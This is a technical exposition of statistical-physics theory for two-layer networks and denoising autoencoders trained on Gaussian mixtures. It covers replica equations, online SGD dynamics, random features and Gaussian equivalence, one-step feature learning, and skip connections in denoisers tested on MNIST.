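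A solver that starts at $m=0$ stays there, so one run should start from small random values of $m_1$ and $m_2$, and another from hidden units that already point along the means. It also helps to find the informative solution at large $\alpha$, where it is easiest to reach, and follow it as $\alpha$ decreases in small steps. If an upward sweep gives a different solution over some range of $\alpha$, both solutions are locally stable there. The one with the lower free energy gives the prediction for the global minimiser, provided replica symmetry holds.

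**Exchanging hidden units.** With output weights $1,1,-1,-1$, each solution has up to four copies that differ only in the order of the units, so one has to sort the units before comparing two runs, for instance by their entries in $m_1$ and $m_2$. Starting the first two units with identical statistics is a more serious problem, because the equations keep those statistics identical and so prevent one unit from specialising in $+\mu_1$ and the other in $-\mu_1$.

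The remaining symmetries can simplify the calculation by reducing the 28 unknowns to 7. If each of the four ReLU units points along its own mean, then $m_1=(a,-a,0,0)$ and $m_2=(0,0,a,-a)$, and $q$ has only three distinct entries: one on the diagonal, one for two units in the same pair and one for units in different pairs. The same is true of $V$. Imposing this symmetry can exclude the best solution, however, so after finding a symmetric solution, one should perturb it, run the full equations and check whether the free energy falls.

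### What online gradient descent reaches

The best available results for trained networks on this mixture come from a different calculation. In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti and colleagues trained both layers of a two-layer network on the square loss by online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with one small update per data point. Their formulas therefore describe the network after a given number of updates, not the minimiser of a risk. There is also no gap between training and test error to predict, because each update uses a new data point.

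The calculation uses the same summary statistics. With time $t$ equal to the number of updates divided by $d$, and learning rate $\eta$, the statistics follow ordinary differential equations as $d\to\infty$. For the output weights and the mean fields of unit $j$ these are

$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=\eta\,\mathbb E\big[(y-f)\,\sigma(h_j)\big]-\eta\kappa a_j,\qquad \frac{dm_{1j}}{dt}=\eta\,a_j\,\mathbb E\big[(y-f)\,\sigma'(h_j)\,\mu_1^\top x\big]-\eta\kappa m_{1j},$$

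where $f$ is the network's output and $\kappa$ is the strength of the weight decay, which plays the role of $\lambda/\alpha$. Within each cluster the fields and $\mu_1^\top x$ are jointly Gaussian, so the averages depend only on $a$, $m_1$, $m_2$ and $q$. The equation for $q$ also has a term proportional to $\eta^2$, from the randomness of individual updates. In a simulation with eight hidden units and $d=1000$, a single training run followed the predicted errors closely.

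To find the error after long training, Refinetti and colleagues looked for points where the statistics stop changing. Four hidden units give 26 equations, which they reduced to four unknowns: two angles between weights and means, and two weight lengths. They set all weight components outside the plane of the means to zero, so that

$$q=\frac{\Delta}{s^2}\left(m_1m_1^\top+m_2m_2^\top\right).$$

This is the replica equation for $q$ without the finite-sample noise, as expected, because online training at long times has unlimited data per dimension. It is approximate at a finite learning rate, since the $\eta^2$ term leaves some noise in the other directions. The result can still be used to test a replica solver, which should give nearly the same values at large $\alpha$ if it uses the same output weights and $\lambda=\alpha\kappa$.

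Four ReLU units came close to the best possible error over the whole range of signal-to-noise ratios, whereas a network with fixed random hidden weights did not. The four units did not match the best possible error exactly, because the square loss and the classification error have different minimisers. In the eight-unit simulation, the hidden weights first moved towards the four means. Their alignment with the means peaked at about $t=300$ and then fell slightly, as the weights moved to a configuration with a lower square loss.

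Weight decay only increased the test error. A strong ridge penalty helped the linear classifier on two clusters because it reduced overfitting to a finite sample. Here every training step uses fresh data, so that kind of overfitting doesn't occur.

Adding hidden units did not lower the final error either. The remaining error comes mostly from points that fall nearer to a mean with the wrong label, which no network can classify reliably. However, wider networks reached the good solution more often in simulations with $d=800$ and $\Delta=0.1$, where the best possible error is 2.5 per cent, with 20 runs for each width.

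The reason may be that more units are more likely to cover all four means. As a crude estimate, if each unit settled on one of the means at random, four units would cover all four 9 per cent of the time, and eight units would do so 62 per cent of the time. Real units influence one another during training, however, and Refinetti and colleagues do not give a full explanation. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) studies, on the same mixture, how extra units interact with the order in which a network sees easy and hard examples.

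Based on agreement with simulations, Refinetti and colleagues conjectured that SGD converges to the differential equations. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2026), in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove such a result for mixtures whose covariances have common eigenvectors, and allow the number of clusters to grow like $\log d$. Their theorem covers non-convex losses, so it can apply to a trained hidden layer if the loss is regular enough. The output weights must be fixed, because all the trained weights in their setting multiply the data directly. Their worked examples are logistic regression and least squares.

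The uninformative solution also affects online training. At $m_1=m_2=0$ the pulls from opposite clusters cancel in the differential equations, so a network that starts exactly there never learns. Random initial weights have an alignment of order $1/\sqrt d$ with the means, which vanishes in the limit, so Refinetti and colleagues start the equations from a small non-zero alignment. If the alignment grows at a rate $g$, it reaches order one after a time of about $\ln d/(2g)$. Online training from random weights therefore needs on the order of $d\ln d$ points, slightly more than the proportional limit provides. This delay comes from the algorithm, because in the solvable network above the minimiser of the risk is already aligned with the means when $n$ is a fixed multiple of $d$.

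A logarithmic excess also appears in a rigorous result for a related task. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) considers inputs from a single Gaussian with XOR labels, so many points lie arbitrarily close to the class boundary. Mini-batch SGD on both layers learns the rule from $d$ times a power of $\log d$ samples, with a network of width polynomial in $d$. The bound on the expected loss falls only like $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, so it shows that learning succeeds as $d$ grows but gives little information about the error at a realistic dimension.

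## Networks with a fixed or once-updated hidden layer

When training changes every weight of a hidden layer whose width grows with $d$, the replica calculation breaks down. It works again if the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights and only the output weights learn. Such a network is called a random-features model. With $p$ hidden units and $p/d$ fixed, its output is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_iz_i,\qquad z_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{F_i^\top x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

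where the $F_i$ have standard Gaussian entries and never change. The trained part is a linear classifier that acts on the $p$ features $z_i$ instead of the $d$ inputs, so it has only one local field, and the $2K$ numbers $m_k$ and $q_k$ determine its test error. One obstacle remains, which is that the features of a Gaussian cluster are not Gaussian. A ReLU, for example, sets about half of them to exactly zero.

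### Gaussian equivalence

The way around this is to replace the features, within each cluster, by Gaussian variables with the same mean and covariance. Take clusters with covariance $\Delta I$ and means of order one. The input to hidden unit $i$ is then Gaussian with variance close to $\Delta$ and mean $F_i^\top\mu_k/\sqrt d$, which is only of order $1/\sqrt d$. Over such a small range the activation is almost linear on average, so a first-order expansion gives the mean of each feature:

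$$\mathbb E_k z_i\approx\kappa_0+\frac{\kappa_1}{\sqrt\Delta}\,\frac{F_i^\top\mu_k}{\sqrt d},\qquad \kappa_0=\mathbb E\,\sigma(\sqrt\Delta\,g),\quad \kappa_1=\mathbb E\,g\,\sigma(\sqrt\Delta\,g),$$

with $g$ a standard Gaussian variable. The numbers $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ are the first two Hermite coefficients of the activation.

The covariance follows in the same way. The inputs to two different hidden units have correlation $F_i^\top F_j/d$, again of order $1/\sqrt d$, and to leading order their features have covariance $\kappa_1^2F_i^\top F_j/d$. The variance of a single feature is larger than $\kappa_1^2$, because it also includes the non-linear part of the activation. In matrix form,

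$$\mathrm{Cov}_k(z)\approx\kappa_1^2\,\frac{FF^\top}{d}+\kappa_\star^2I,\qquad \kappa_\star^2=\mathbb E\,\sigma(\sqrt\Delta\,g)^2-\kappa_0^2-\kappa_1^2 .$$

A linear map of the input with added noise has exactly these means and covariances:

$$z\;\approx\;\kappa_0\mathbf 1+\frac{\kappa_1}{\sqrt\Delta}\,\frac{Fx}{\sqrt d}+\kappa_\star\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian vector, drawn afresh for each data point. For a ReLU and $\Delta=1$, the three coefficients are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The non-linear part of the activation has become noise.

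Gaussian equivalence is the statement that this replacement leaves the limiting training and test errors unchanged. It is plausible because the errors depend on the features only through their weighted sum, and a sum of many weakly dependent terms is approximately Gaussian even when the terms are not. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved a bound on the distance between such sums and Gaussian variables. The bound is small when the vectors $F_i$ are nearly orthogonal and no single output weight is very large. The theorem treats the weights as given, but trained weights depend on the features. Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence also holds for trained weights. Later work proved it for weights that minimise an empirical risk, and then for mixtures, according to the survey in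 *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step*.

After the replacement, the saddle-point equations for a linear classifier apply with $p$ in place of $d$, $n/p$ in place of $\alpha$, and the feature means and covariances in place of $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$. If every cluster has covariance $\Delta I$, all the feature covariances are equal, so they share eigenvectors.

The rule that averages the labelled points, which is also the limit of a strong ridge penalty, again needs no computer. For two equally likely clusters with means $\pm\mu$ and $\|\mu\|=\Delta=1$, let $\psi=p/d$ and let $\varphi=\kappa_1^2/(\kappa_1^2+\kappa_\star^2)$ be the linear share of the feature variance. Once the constant $\kappa_0$ has been subtracted from the features, the test error is

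$$\epsilon_g=Q\!\left(\frac{\varphi\sqrt\psi}{\sqrt{\varphi(1+\varphi\psi)+(1+\varphi^2\psi)/\alpha}}\right).$$

A ReLU has $\varphi=0.73$, and at $\alpha=2$ its error is 30 per cent for $p=d$, 27 per cent for $p=2d$ and 22 per cent for $p=10d$. As the width grows, the error approaches 21 per cent, the error of the same rule applied directly to the inputs. The random layer therefore only raises the error here, and extra width reduces this effect by averaging out the noise. An even activation such as $|h|$ has $\varphi=0$, and the network then stays at chance for any $\alpha$ and any fixed $p/d$.

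### Why random features fail on the XOR mixture

A linear classifier is the right tool for two clusters, but without a bias it cannot learn the XOR mixture. Under Gaussian equivalence, the means $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$ become $\pm F\mu_1$ and $\pm F\mu_2$, up to a common factor and a common shift, so the clusters still form an XOR layout in feature space. Refinetti and colleagues therefore conclude in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* that, at any fixed separation, random features do no better than chance when $n$, $p$ and $d$ grow together. In their simulations with $p=2d$, the random-features model's error moved towards that of random guessing as $d$ increased.

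To find out when random features do succeed, one has to keep the next term of the expansion. With $\kappa_2=\mathbb E\,(g^2-1)\,\sigma(\sqrt\Delta\,g)$, this term adds

$$\frac{\kappa_2}{2\Delta}\,\frac{(F_i^\top\mu_k)^2}{d}$$

to the mean of feature $i$. It is the same for $+\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ but different for $\mu_2$, which is exactly what a linear readout needs. If the means have length $s$, each feature contributes a difference of order $s^2/(\Delta d)$ between the classes, and $p$ features together give a difference of length $\sqrt p\,s^2/(\Delta d)$. The noise along any one direction is of order one. The classes therefore become separable when

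$$\frac{s}{\sqrt\Delta}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\sqrt d}{p^{1/4}} .$$

Refinetti and colleagues found the same scaling from their formula for the error with abundant data. They computed the error for several dimensions, widths and noise levels, and all the results fell on a single curve when plotted against $\sqrt{\Delta d}/p^{1/4}$ at fixed $s$. With limited data, they replaced $p$ by the smaller of $n$ and $p$, based on earlier results for random features rather than a new calculation for the mixture.

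At fixed separation, both the width and the sample size must therefore be of order $d^2$. For $s=2$, $\Delta=1$ and $d=1000$, the condition gives about 60,000 hidden units and as many training points, ignoring constants. An infinitely wide layer, which is equivalent to a kernel method, does not help while $n$ is proportional to $d$. If $n$ and $p$ stay proportional to $d$, the separation must instead grow like $d^{1/4}$. At that scale, the distances between pairs of points also begin to reveal the clusters without any training.

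If the activation is odd, like the hyperbolic tangent, and the network has no biases, its output changes sign when $x$ does. The network then misclassifies exactly half of all points, as a linear classifier without a bias does, regardless of the network's width, the sample size or the cluster separation.

Refinetti and colleagues also tried a mixture whose means are a distance of order $\sqrt d$ apart along one axis but only of order one apart along the other. The large component pushes the hidden units out of the range where the activation is effectively linear, so random features do better than chance. But their error does not fall to zero as $d$ grows, because clusters with opposite labels stay a distance of order one apart in feature space. A network with ten trained hidden units did better than random features on this mixture too.

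### Where the equivalence breaks down

If random features need about $d^2$ points to learn a task like XOR, a theory of them should cover that many points. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, tested whether the Gaussian replacement still works with that many points. Their two classes both have mean zero. One has identity covariance, and the other has variance 6 instead of 1 along a single hidden direction. The XOR classes also have equal means and differ in their variances along $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.

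With $n$ proportional to $d$, the replica prediction closely matched simulations of random features for several values of $d$, and both approached chance performance. With $n$ proportional to $d^2$, the random-features model learned the task, though less well than a trained network, and the Gaussian theory no longer predicted its error. Székely and colleagues suggest that the hidden direction creates a dominant direction in the covariance of the features. The readout must rely on that direction to solve the task, so its output is no longer a sum of many small contributions.

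The hidden layer in these experiments had width $5d$. The estimate for XOR requires both $n$ and the width to be of order $d^2$, which suggests that random features with $n\propto d^2$ would do worse at much larger $d$ unless the layer were also made wider than $5d$.

The theory can still hold when the sample is large. Székely and colleagues rescaled the free energy and obtained predictions that still matched simulations at $n\propto d^2$, although only at $d=20$. They did this for two clusters with means $\pm\mu$ and identity covariance, and for two tasks with labels from a teacher. The theory's validity seems to depend on whether the information about the label is concentrated in a direction that also dominates the features.

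In a harder version of the task, both classes have the same mean and covariance and first differ in their fourth-order statistics. Random features stayed at chance even with $n\propto d^2$ samples, because with that much data they can fit at most quadratic functions of the input, and this task needs a polynomial of degree four. Trained two-layer networks learned the task with a sample size of the same order.

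### One large gradient step

A network can escape these limits without being fully trained. Suppose the first layer takes one gradient step on $n_0$ points and then stays fixed, while ridge regression on fresh points determines the output weights. Using fresh points keeps the hidden layer independent of the regression data, which makes the analysis much easier.

For the square loss, and an initial output close to zero, the step changes the weights of unit $i$ by an amount proportional to

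$$a_i\,\frac1{n_0}\sum_{\nu=1}^{n_0}y^\nu\,\sigma'(w_i^\top x^\nu)\,x^\nu .$$

If $\sigma'$ is replaced by its mean, the gradient step moves every hidden unit's weights along the same vector, scaled by $a_i$. This vector is $v=\frac1{n_0}\sum_\nu y^\nu x^\nu$, the average of the points multiplied by their labels, which was used earlier as a classifier. The step therefore adds a rank-one matrix, called a spike, to the random weights. For two clusters with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Delta I$, the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $\mu$ is $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+\Delta d/n_0}$, or 0.71 for $\|\mu\|=\Delta=1$ and $n_0=d$.

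Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, carried out the replica calculation for such a network. Their inputs come from a single isotropic Gaussian, and the label is a non-linear function of one projection of the input. The step size is proportional to $d$, large enough for the spike to change the input of each hidden unit by an amount of order one. Ordinary Gaussian equivalence then fails, but it holds again once one fixes the projection $t$ of the data point on the spike:

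$$z\;\approx\;\kappa_0(t)\mathbf 1+\kappa_1(t)\,Wx+\kappa_\star(t)\,\xi .$$

Here $W$ is the random part of the first-layer weights, and the three coefficients come from the shifted activation $\sigma(\,\cdot+bt)$, where $b$ is the strength of the spike. The network can now express non-linear functions of $t$, but still only linear functions of the input in the other directions. The features follow a Gaussian mixture with a continuum of clusters, one for each value of $t$, so the replica calculation for mixtures still applies, with a few more summary statistics to track the spike.

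Updating the hidden layer once clearly improves on random features when the label is the sine of a standard Gaussian projection. The label has variance 0.432, of which a linear function can explain 0.368, so no random-features model can have a mean squared error below 0.064 in the proportional limit. In simulations at $d=2000$, networks updated once had errors below 0.064, and these errors closely followed the predicted curves. The agreement is better than one might expect, because the theory treats the random part of the updated weights as unstructured, which is only approximately true.

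One step does not generally lead to perfect learning, however. Cui and colleagues show that if all the output weights start equal, the network can fit only combinations of two functions of $t$, $\kappa_0(t)$ and $t\,\kappa_1(t)$. This limits accuracy even when $n_0/d$ is so large that the spike points exactly in the right direction. Giving the output weights several different initial values helps, since each additional value generally adds two more functions.

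The size of the step determines how non-linear the network becomes. If the spike is too small, the linear equivalent still describes the features, and the network is no better than a linear model. At intermediate step sizes, the network can learn polynomials of limited degree along the spike.

For the XOR mixture, even the largest step should not help. The labelled points from $+\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ cancel in the average $v$, as do those from $\pm\mu_2$. Only sampling noise remains in $v$, so the spike points in a direction unrelated to the means. Information about the means enters the gradient only through the next Hermite term of $\sigma'$, which at this step size changes each hidden unit's mean input by only order $1/\sqrt d$. So in the proportional limit, the clusters keep their XOR layout in feature space.

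### One step on structured mixtures

Demir and Doğan extended the one-step analysis to mixtures in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step*. Their clusters all have mean zero and differ only in covariance. Each covariance is the identity plus a finite number of directions with extra variance, and all have the same trace. This imitates real data sets, where a few directions account for much of the variation. The label depends on one projection of the input or on the cluster index, and the activation must have bounded derivatives. The result for the test error also assumes that the minimal risk varies smoothly when one adds a small multiple of the test error to it.

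In this setting, a larger variance in the data has much the same effect as a larger step, because it makes both the vector $v$ and the projections of new points on it longer. The theory therefore depends on the product of the step size $\eta$ and the largest eigenvalue $\|\Sigma\|$ of the overall covariance. Suppose that this product grows like $d^{\,\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. The spike and the high-variance directions then shift the input of each hidden unit by about $d^{\,\zeta-1}$, up to logarithmic factors. In a Taylor expansion of the activation, the term of order $l$ is negligible if it is smaller than $1/d$, which requires $l(1-\zeta)>1$. Only the lower orders matter, so a polynomial can replace the activation:

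| Exponent $\zeta$ | Degree of the equivalent polynomial |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 2 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | 3 |
| 3/4 to 4/5 | 4 |

The polynomial has the same Hermite coefficients as the activation up to the given degree, and independent Gaussian noise replaces the higher-degree terms. Demir and Doğan prove that the network and this "Hermite model" have the same limiting training and test errors. Once the proof fixes the cluster and the point's projections on the spike and the high-variance directions, the features are equivalent to Gaussian ones. For the first row of the table, the Hermite model is the noisy linear map of the random-features model. The required degree grows without bound as $\zeta$ approaches 1, and the polynomial theorem does not cover $\zeta=1$, though degree four was enough in simulations with $\zeta$ close to 1.

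The simulations used 1000 training points in 1000 dimensions, drawn from two equally likely clusters with one high-variance direction each. For ReLU, hyperbolic tangent and sigmoid activations, the network and the Hermite model had nearly equal test errors at every width tried. Both errors came from simulations. The theorem replaces the network with a simpler model, but it does not give the error as the solution of a few equations, whereas the saddle-point equations do.

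The covariance structure had a clear effect on the error:

- A larger $\zeta$ lowered the test error. For a given $\zeta$, the error was lower when more of the product came from the variance of the data and less from the step size.
- The error fell as the high-variance directions of the two clusters became more parallel. When they coincide, the mixture reduces to a single Gaussian.
- Clusters with more high-variance directions were easier to learn from. The simulations drew the extra variances at random, so having more of them also raised the largest one, which probably explains the effect.

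A large variance need not help. In the simulations that mapped the error over both exponents, the label depended on the sum of the two high-variance directions, so these directions were also the informative ones. If the label depended on a low-variance direction instead, the extra variance could well hurt performance, as it did for the ridge classifier with noisy irrelevant coordinates.

The restriction to zero means is awkward for classification, where the means usually carry much of the information. Demir and Doğan argue that a non-zero mean acts like another high-variance direction, provided its squared length is at most of order $\|\Sigma\|$. They omit the details of the proof, but their simulations with non-zero means showed close agreement between the two models.

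Extending the theory to more steps is difficult at this width. According to *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026), earlier analyses of several steps assumed far fewer hidden units than input dimensions, and wide networks can need very different step sizes. The paper compares one and two steps with $n$, $d$ and the width all proportional, for step sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of the width.

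## Denoising autoencoders trained on mixtures

The denoising autoencoder is the best-studied network on Gaussian mixtures among those with a fully trained non-linear hidden layer. It is trained to recover a clean data point from a corrupted one. Its input and output have the same dimension, and the hidden layer between them is narrow. Much larger denoising networks are the core of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders* (Cui and Zdeborová, 2023) calculates the error of a version with one hidden layer and compares it with simulations and image data.

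### The task and the network

A clean point $x$ comes from a Gaussian mixture, and the network receives

$$\tilde x=\sqrt{1-\Delta}\,x+\sqrt\Delta\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The noise level $\Delta$ runs from 0, for a clean input, to 1, for pure noise. (In earlier examples $\Delta$ was the variance of the clusters. Here $\bar\gamma=\frac1d\sum_k\rho_k\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_k$ denotes their average variance per coordinate.) The network computes

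$$f(\tilde x)=b\,\tilde x+\frac{w}{\sqrt d}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w^\top\tilde x}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The first term is a skip connection, which multiplies the input by a trainable number $b$ and passes the result to the output. The second is the bottleneck, which compresses the input into $r$ numbers and expands them again. Its two layers share the weights $w$ (weight tying).

Training chooses $b$ and $w$ to minimise half the summed squared error $\|x-f(\tilde x)\|^2$ plus the usual ridge penalty. The published definition of the risk omits the factor of one half, but the derivation includes it, which matters when matching $\lambda$ to a simulation. The risk is not convex in $w$, even for a linear activation.

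### Why the skip strength comes first

Expanding the square separates the two parts of the network. With $h=w^\top\tilde x/\sqrt d$,

$$\|x-f(\tilde x)\|^2=\|x-b\tilde x\|^2-2\,\sigma(h)^\top\frac{w^\top(x-b\tilde x)}{\sqrt d}+\sigma(h)^\top\frac{w^\top w}{d}\,\sigma(h).$$

The first term is a sum over $d$ coordinates, so it is of order $d$. The other two contain only $r$-dimensional quantities of order one. Summed over the $n=\alpha d$ training points, the first term contributes order $d^2$ to the risk, and everything that involves $w$ contributes only order $d$. To leading order, $b$ therefore minimises the first term alone, whatever the weights are.

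By the law of large numbers, that term is close to $d\,[(1-b\sqrt{1-\Delta})^2\,\bar\gamma+b^2\Delta]$ for every point, and its minimum is at

$$\hat b=\frac{\bar\gamma\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\bar\gamma(1-\Delta)+\Delta .$$

This value does not depend on the sample size, the activation, the width or $\lambda$. The terms with $w$ and the randomness of the sample shift $b$ by only about $1/d$. Such a shift changes the risk by order one, which is negligible beside the terms of order $d$ that determine the weights. The same separation appears in the replica calculation, where the exponent has a term of order $d^2$ that contains only $b$. In the review by Cui, noise is added without shrinking the clean point, which gives the simpler formula $\hat b=\bar\gamma/(\bar\gamma+\Delta)$.

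### One more order parameter and the error formula

With $b$ fixed, the input to the hidden units splits into a field from the clean point and a field from the noise:

$$y=\frac{w^\top x}{\sqrt d},\qquad e=\sqrt\Delta\,\frac{w^\top\xi}{\sqrt d},\qquad h=\sqrt{1-\Delta}\,y+e .$$

The projection of the remaining error $x-\hat b\tilde x$ on the weights is $g=(1-\hat b\sqrt{1-\Delta})\,y-\hat b\,e$. Writing $Q=w^\top w/d$, the part of the loss that depends on the weights is

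$$\ell=\tfrac12\,\sigma(h)^\top Q\,\sigma(h)-\sigma(h)^\top g .$$

This loss fits the sequence multi-index template but, unlike the classifier losses considered so far, it depends directly on $Q$, because $Q$ sets the length of the bottleneck's output. The covariance of the noise field, $\Delta Q$, also depends on $Q$. The calculation therefore needs $Q$ as an additional order parameter, with its own spread and two conjugate variables. With one hidden unit, there are $6K+4$ unknowns, or 16 for two clusters. The proximal step minimises over $y$ and $e$ together.

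The only other change to the general saddle-point equations is that the matrix $\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\mathbb E[\sigma(h)\sigma(h)^\top]$, evaluated at the proximal point, is added to $\lambda$ wherever $\lambda$ appears. Large weights produce a large output, so the squared error itself acts as a ridge penalty. This may explain why lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.001 barely changed the curves that Cui and Zdeborová computed.

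On a new point from cluster $k$, $y$ is Gaussian with mean $m_k$ and covariance $q_k$, and $e$ is an independent Gaussian with mean zero. The mean squared test error is then

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mathrm{MSE}_0+\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E\left[\sigma(h)^\top Q\,\sigma(h)-2\,\sigma(h)^\top g\right],$$

$$\mathrm{MSE}_0=d\,\hat b^2\Delta+\left(1-\hat b\sqrt{1-\Delta}\right)^2\left(d\,\bar\gamma+\sum_k\rho_k\|\mu_k\|^2\right).$$

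$\mathrm{MSE}_0$ is the error of the skip connection alone. Replacing $y$ and $e$ with their proximal values in the first formula gives the training error, as it did for classifiers.

The formula becomes simpler for two equally likely clusters at $\pm\mu$ with covariance $\bar\gamma I$, one hidden unit and an odd activation such as tanh. Within a cluster, $g$ and $h$ are then uncorrelated, precisely because $\hat b$ is the best rescaling, and

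$$\mathrm{MSE}-\mathrm{MSE}_0=Q\,\mathbb E[\sigma(h)^2]-\frac{2\Delta}{\Gamma}\,m\,\mathbb E[\sigma(h)],\qquad h\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\sqrt{1-\Delta}\,m,\;\Gamma Q\right).$$

The first term is never negative, so the bottleneck can lower the error only if training aligns its weights with $\mu$. If the data form a single cluster centred at zero, $m=0$ and the bottleneck can only raise the error. In simulations with a single cluster, the error was slightly higher than with the skip connection alone.

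### What each part of the network contributes

Cui and Zdeborová's main example uses two such clusters, with $\|\mu\|=1$ and $\bar\gamma=0.09$, and a network with one tanh unit. The table gives values from the formulas at four noise levels. The last column gives the gain of the best possible denoiser, which uses the exact mixture distribution.

| $\Delta$ | Skip strength $\hat b$ | Error of skip alone, per dimension | Extra error without skip, per dimension | Largest possible gain over skip alone, in total |
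|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The two parts contribute on very different scales. At $d=700$ and $\Delta=0.3$, the skip connection alone has an error of 52.7, and the best possible denoiser lowers it only to 52.2. A network without the skip connection has an error of about 63. Its output lies in an $r$-dimensional space, so it can reproduce the cluster mean but loses nearly all the variation within the cluster. In general, removing the skip connection costs

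$$\frac1d\left(\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{no skip}}-\mathrm{MSE}\right)=\frac{\bar\gamma^2(1-\Delta)}{\Gamma}.$$

Simulations at $d=700$ agreed closely with this formula. They also showed that the network without a skip connection performs almost exactly like denoising by principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the noisy point onto the direction of largest variance in the training data. The full network therefore beats PCA by an amount proportional to $d$. But to leading order, this whole advantage comes from the single number $b$, and adding the same rescaling to PCA would remove most of it.

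Comparing the full network with the skip connection alone shows what the hidden layer contributes. At $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the full network has the lower error up to a certain noise level, with the largest gain at intermediate noise. Above that level it overfits and has the higher error, although it could match the skip connection by setting $w=0$. A larger $\lambda$ suppresses this overfitting. As $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 8, the network improves on the skip connection over a wider range of noise levels, and at $\alpha=8$ its error is close to the lowest possible. A scaling argument suggests that the gap between the error and its limit shrinks as $1/\alpha$.

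That limit is not quite the optimum. For this mixture the best possible denoiser is

$$\hat b\,\tilde x+\frac{\Delta}{\Gamma}\,\mu\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\Gamma}\,\mu^\top\tilde x\right),$$

which has the same form as the network but uses vectors of different lengths inside and outside the tanh. Tied weights force the two lengths to be equal, and this is correct only when $\Delta=\sqrt{1-\Delta}$, at $\Delta\approx0.62$. The loss is small elsewhere. At $\Delta=0.3$ with unlimited data, the best tied network gains 0.50 over the skip connection, against 0.52 for the optimum. A linear activation gains 0.45, so the non-linearity does help here. Cui and Zdeborová found the same ordering of tanh and linear units at $\alpha=1$.

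Untying the weights allows the exact optimum, but it gave a higher test error in their simulations. They suspect that training got stuck in local minima. Overfitting is another possible cause, because the untied network has twice as many weights and was trained on a sample that was no larger.

A denoiser given $\mu$ is a demanding benchmark for a network trained on $n=d$ points. Cui and Zdeborová therefore calculated a second benchmark, the lowest error possible when $\bar\gamma$, $\Delta$ and the Gaussian distribution of $\mu$ are known but $\mu$ itself must be learned from the data. At $\alpha=1$, the trained network's error is close to this second benchmark at low noise but further above it at higher noise. A much simpler method estimates $\mu$ by PCA on the clean training points and inserts the estimate into the optimal formula. Its error practically matches the second benchmark. The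 clusters are so compact that the PCA estimate already has a cosine of about 0.95 with $\mu$ at $\alpha=1$. Unlike the network, which learns everything from examples, this method requires $\bar\gamma$ and $\Delta$ to be known.

The alignment between the trained weights and $\mu$ is strongest at intermediate noise. With little noise, the skip connection nearly recovers the clean input, so moving the output towards a cluster mean barely reduces the error and the weights stay small. As the noise grows, $\hat b$ falls, the weights grow and the output depends more on the cluster means. The same pattern appeared for two clusters whose covariances had different eigenvectors.

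The skip connection also matters when a denoiser generates new data. *Analysis of learning a flow-based generative model from limited sample complexity* (2023) uses a trained autoencoder of this kind to turn Gaussian noise gradually into samples from a two-cluster mixture. Without the skip connection, the model generates only two points, at plus and minus the estimated mean, and loses all variation within the clusters. For purely linear autoencoders, *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections on the Generalization* (2025) drops the assumptions of Gaussian inputs and tied weights. In that setting, the skip connection partly flattens a peak in the test error that resembles the interpolation peak of ridge regression.

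All these results describe a network after training. In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) instead use differential equations for the order parameters to follow online gradient descent in the same general class of models. They then use control theory to find the best training schedules, including how to vary the noise while training a denoising autoencoder.

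### Simulations and image data

To test the main example, Cui and Zdeborová trained the network at $d=700$ with Adam for 2000 passes over the full training set and averaged the results over ten runs. The test error, the skip strength, the length of the weights and their cosine with $\mu$ all followed the predictions. The theory describes the global minimum of a non-convex risk, which Adam is not guaranteed to find, so the agreement suggests that bad local minima are not a serious obstacle in this example.

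They also applied the formulas to images of handwritten digits from MNIST and clothing from FashionMNIST. They kept two similar classes from each data set, the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and boots and shoes from FashionMNIST. They treated each class as one Gaussian cluster, estimated its mean and covariance from about 6000 images, and inserted these into the version of the equations that allows the covariances to have different eigenvectors. They trained the networks on 784 images with 784 pixels each, so $\alpha=1$.

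The predicted gain over the skip connection closely matched the measured gain on both data sets, although images are far from Gaussian. The predictions for the skip strength and the cosine were also accurate, but the length of the weight vector differed from the theory at high noise.

The denoised images show what each of the two parts contributes. Given a noisy 7 with a horizontal bar through its stem, the network without a skip connection returned a sharp picture of the average 7, without the bar. PCA gave nearly the same picture. The skip connection alone kept the bar but left the image blurred. The full network kept the bar and improved the contrast by adding a faint average 7.

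### Structure that PCA cannot see

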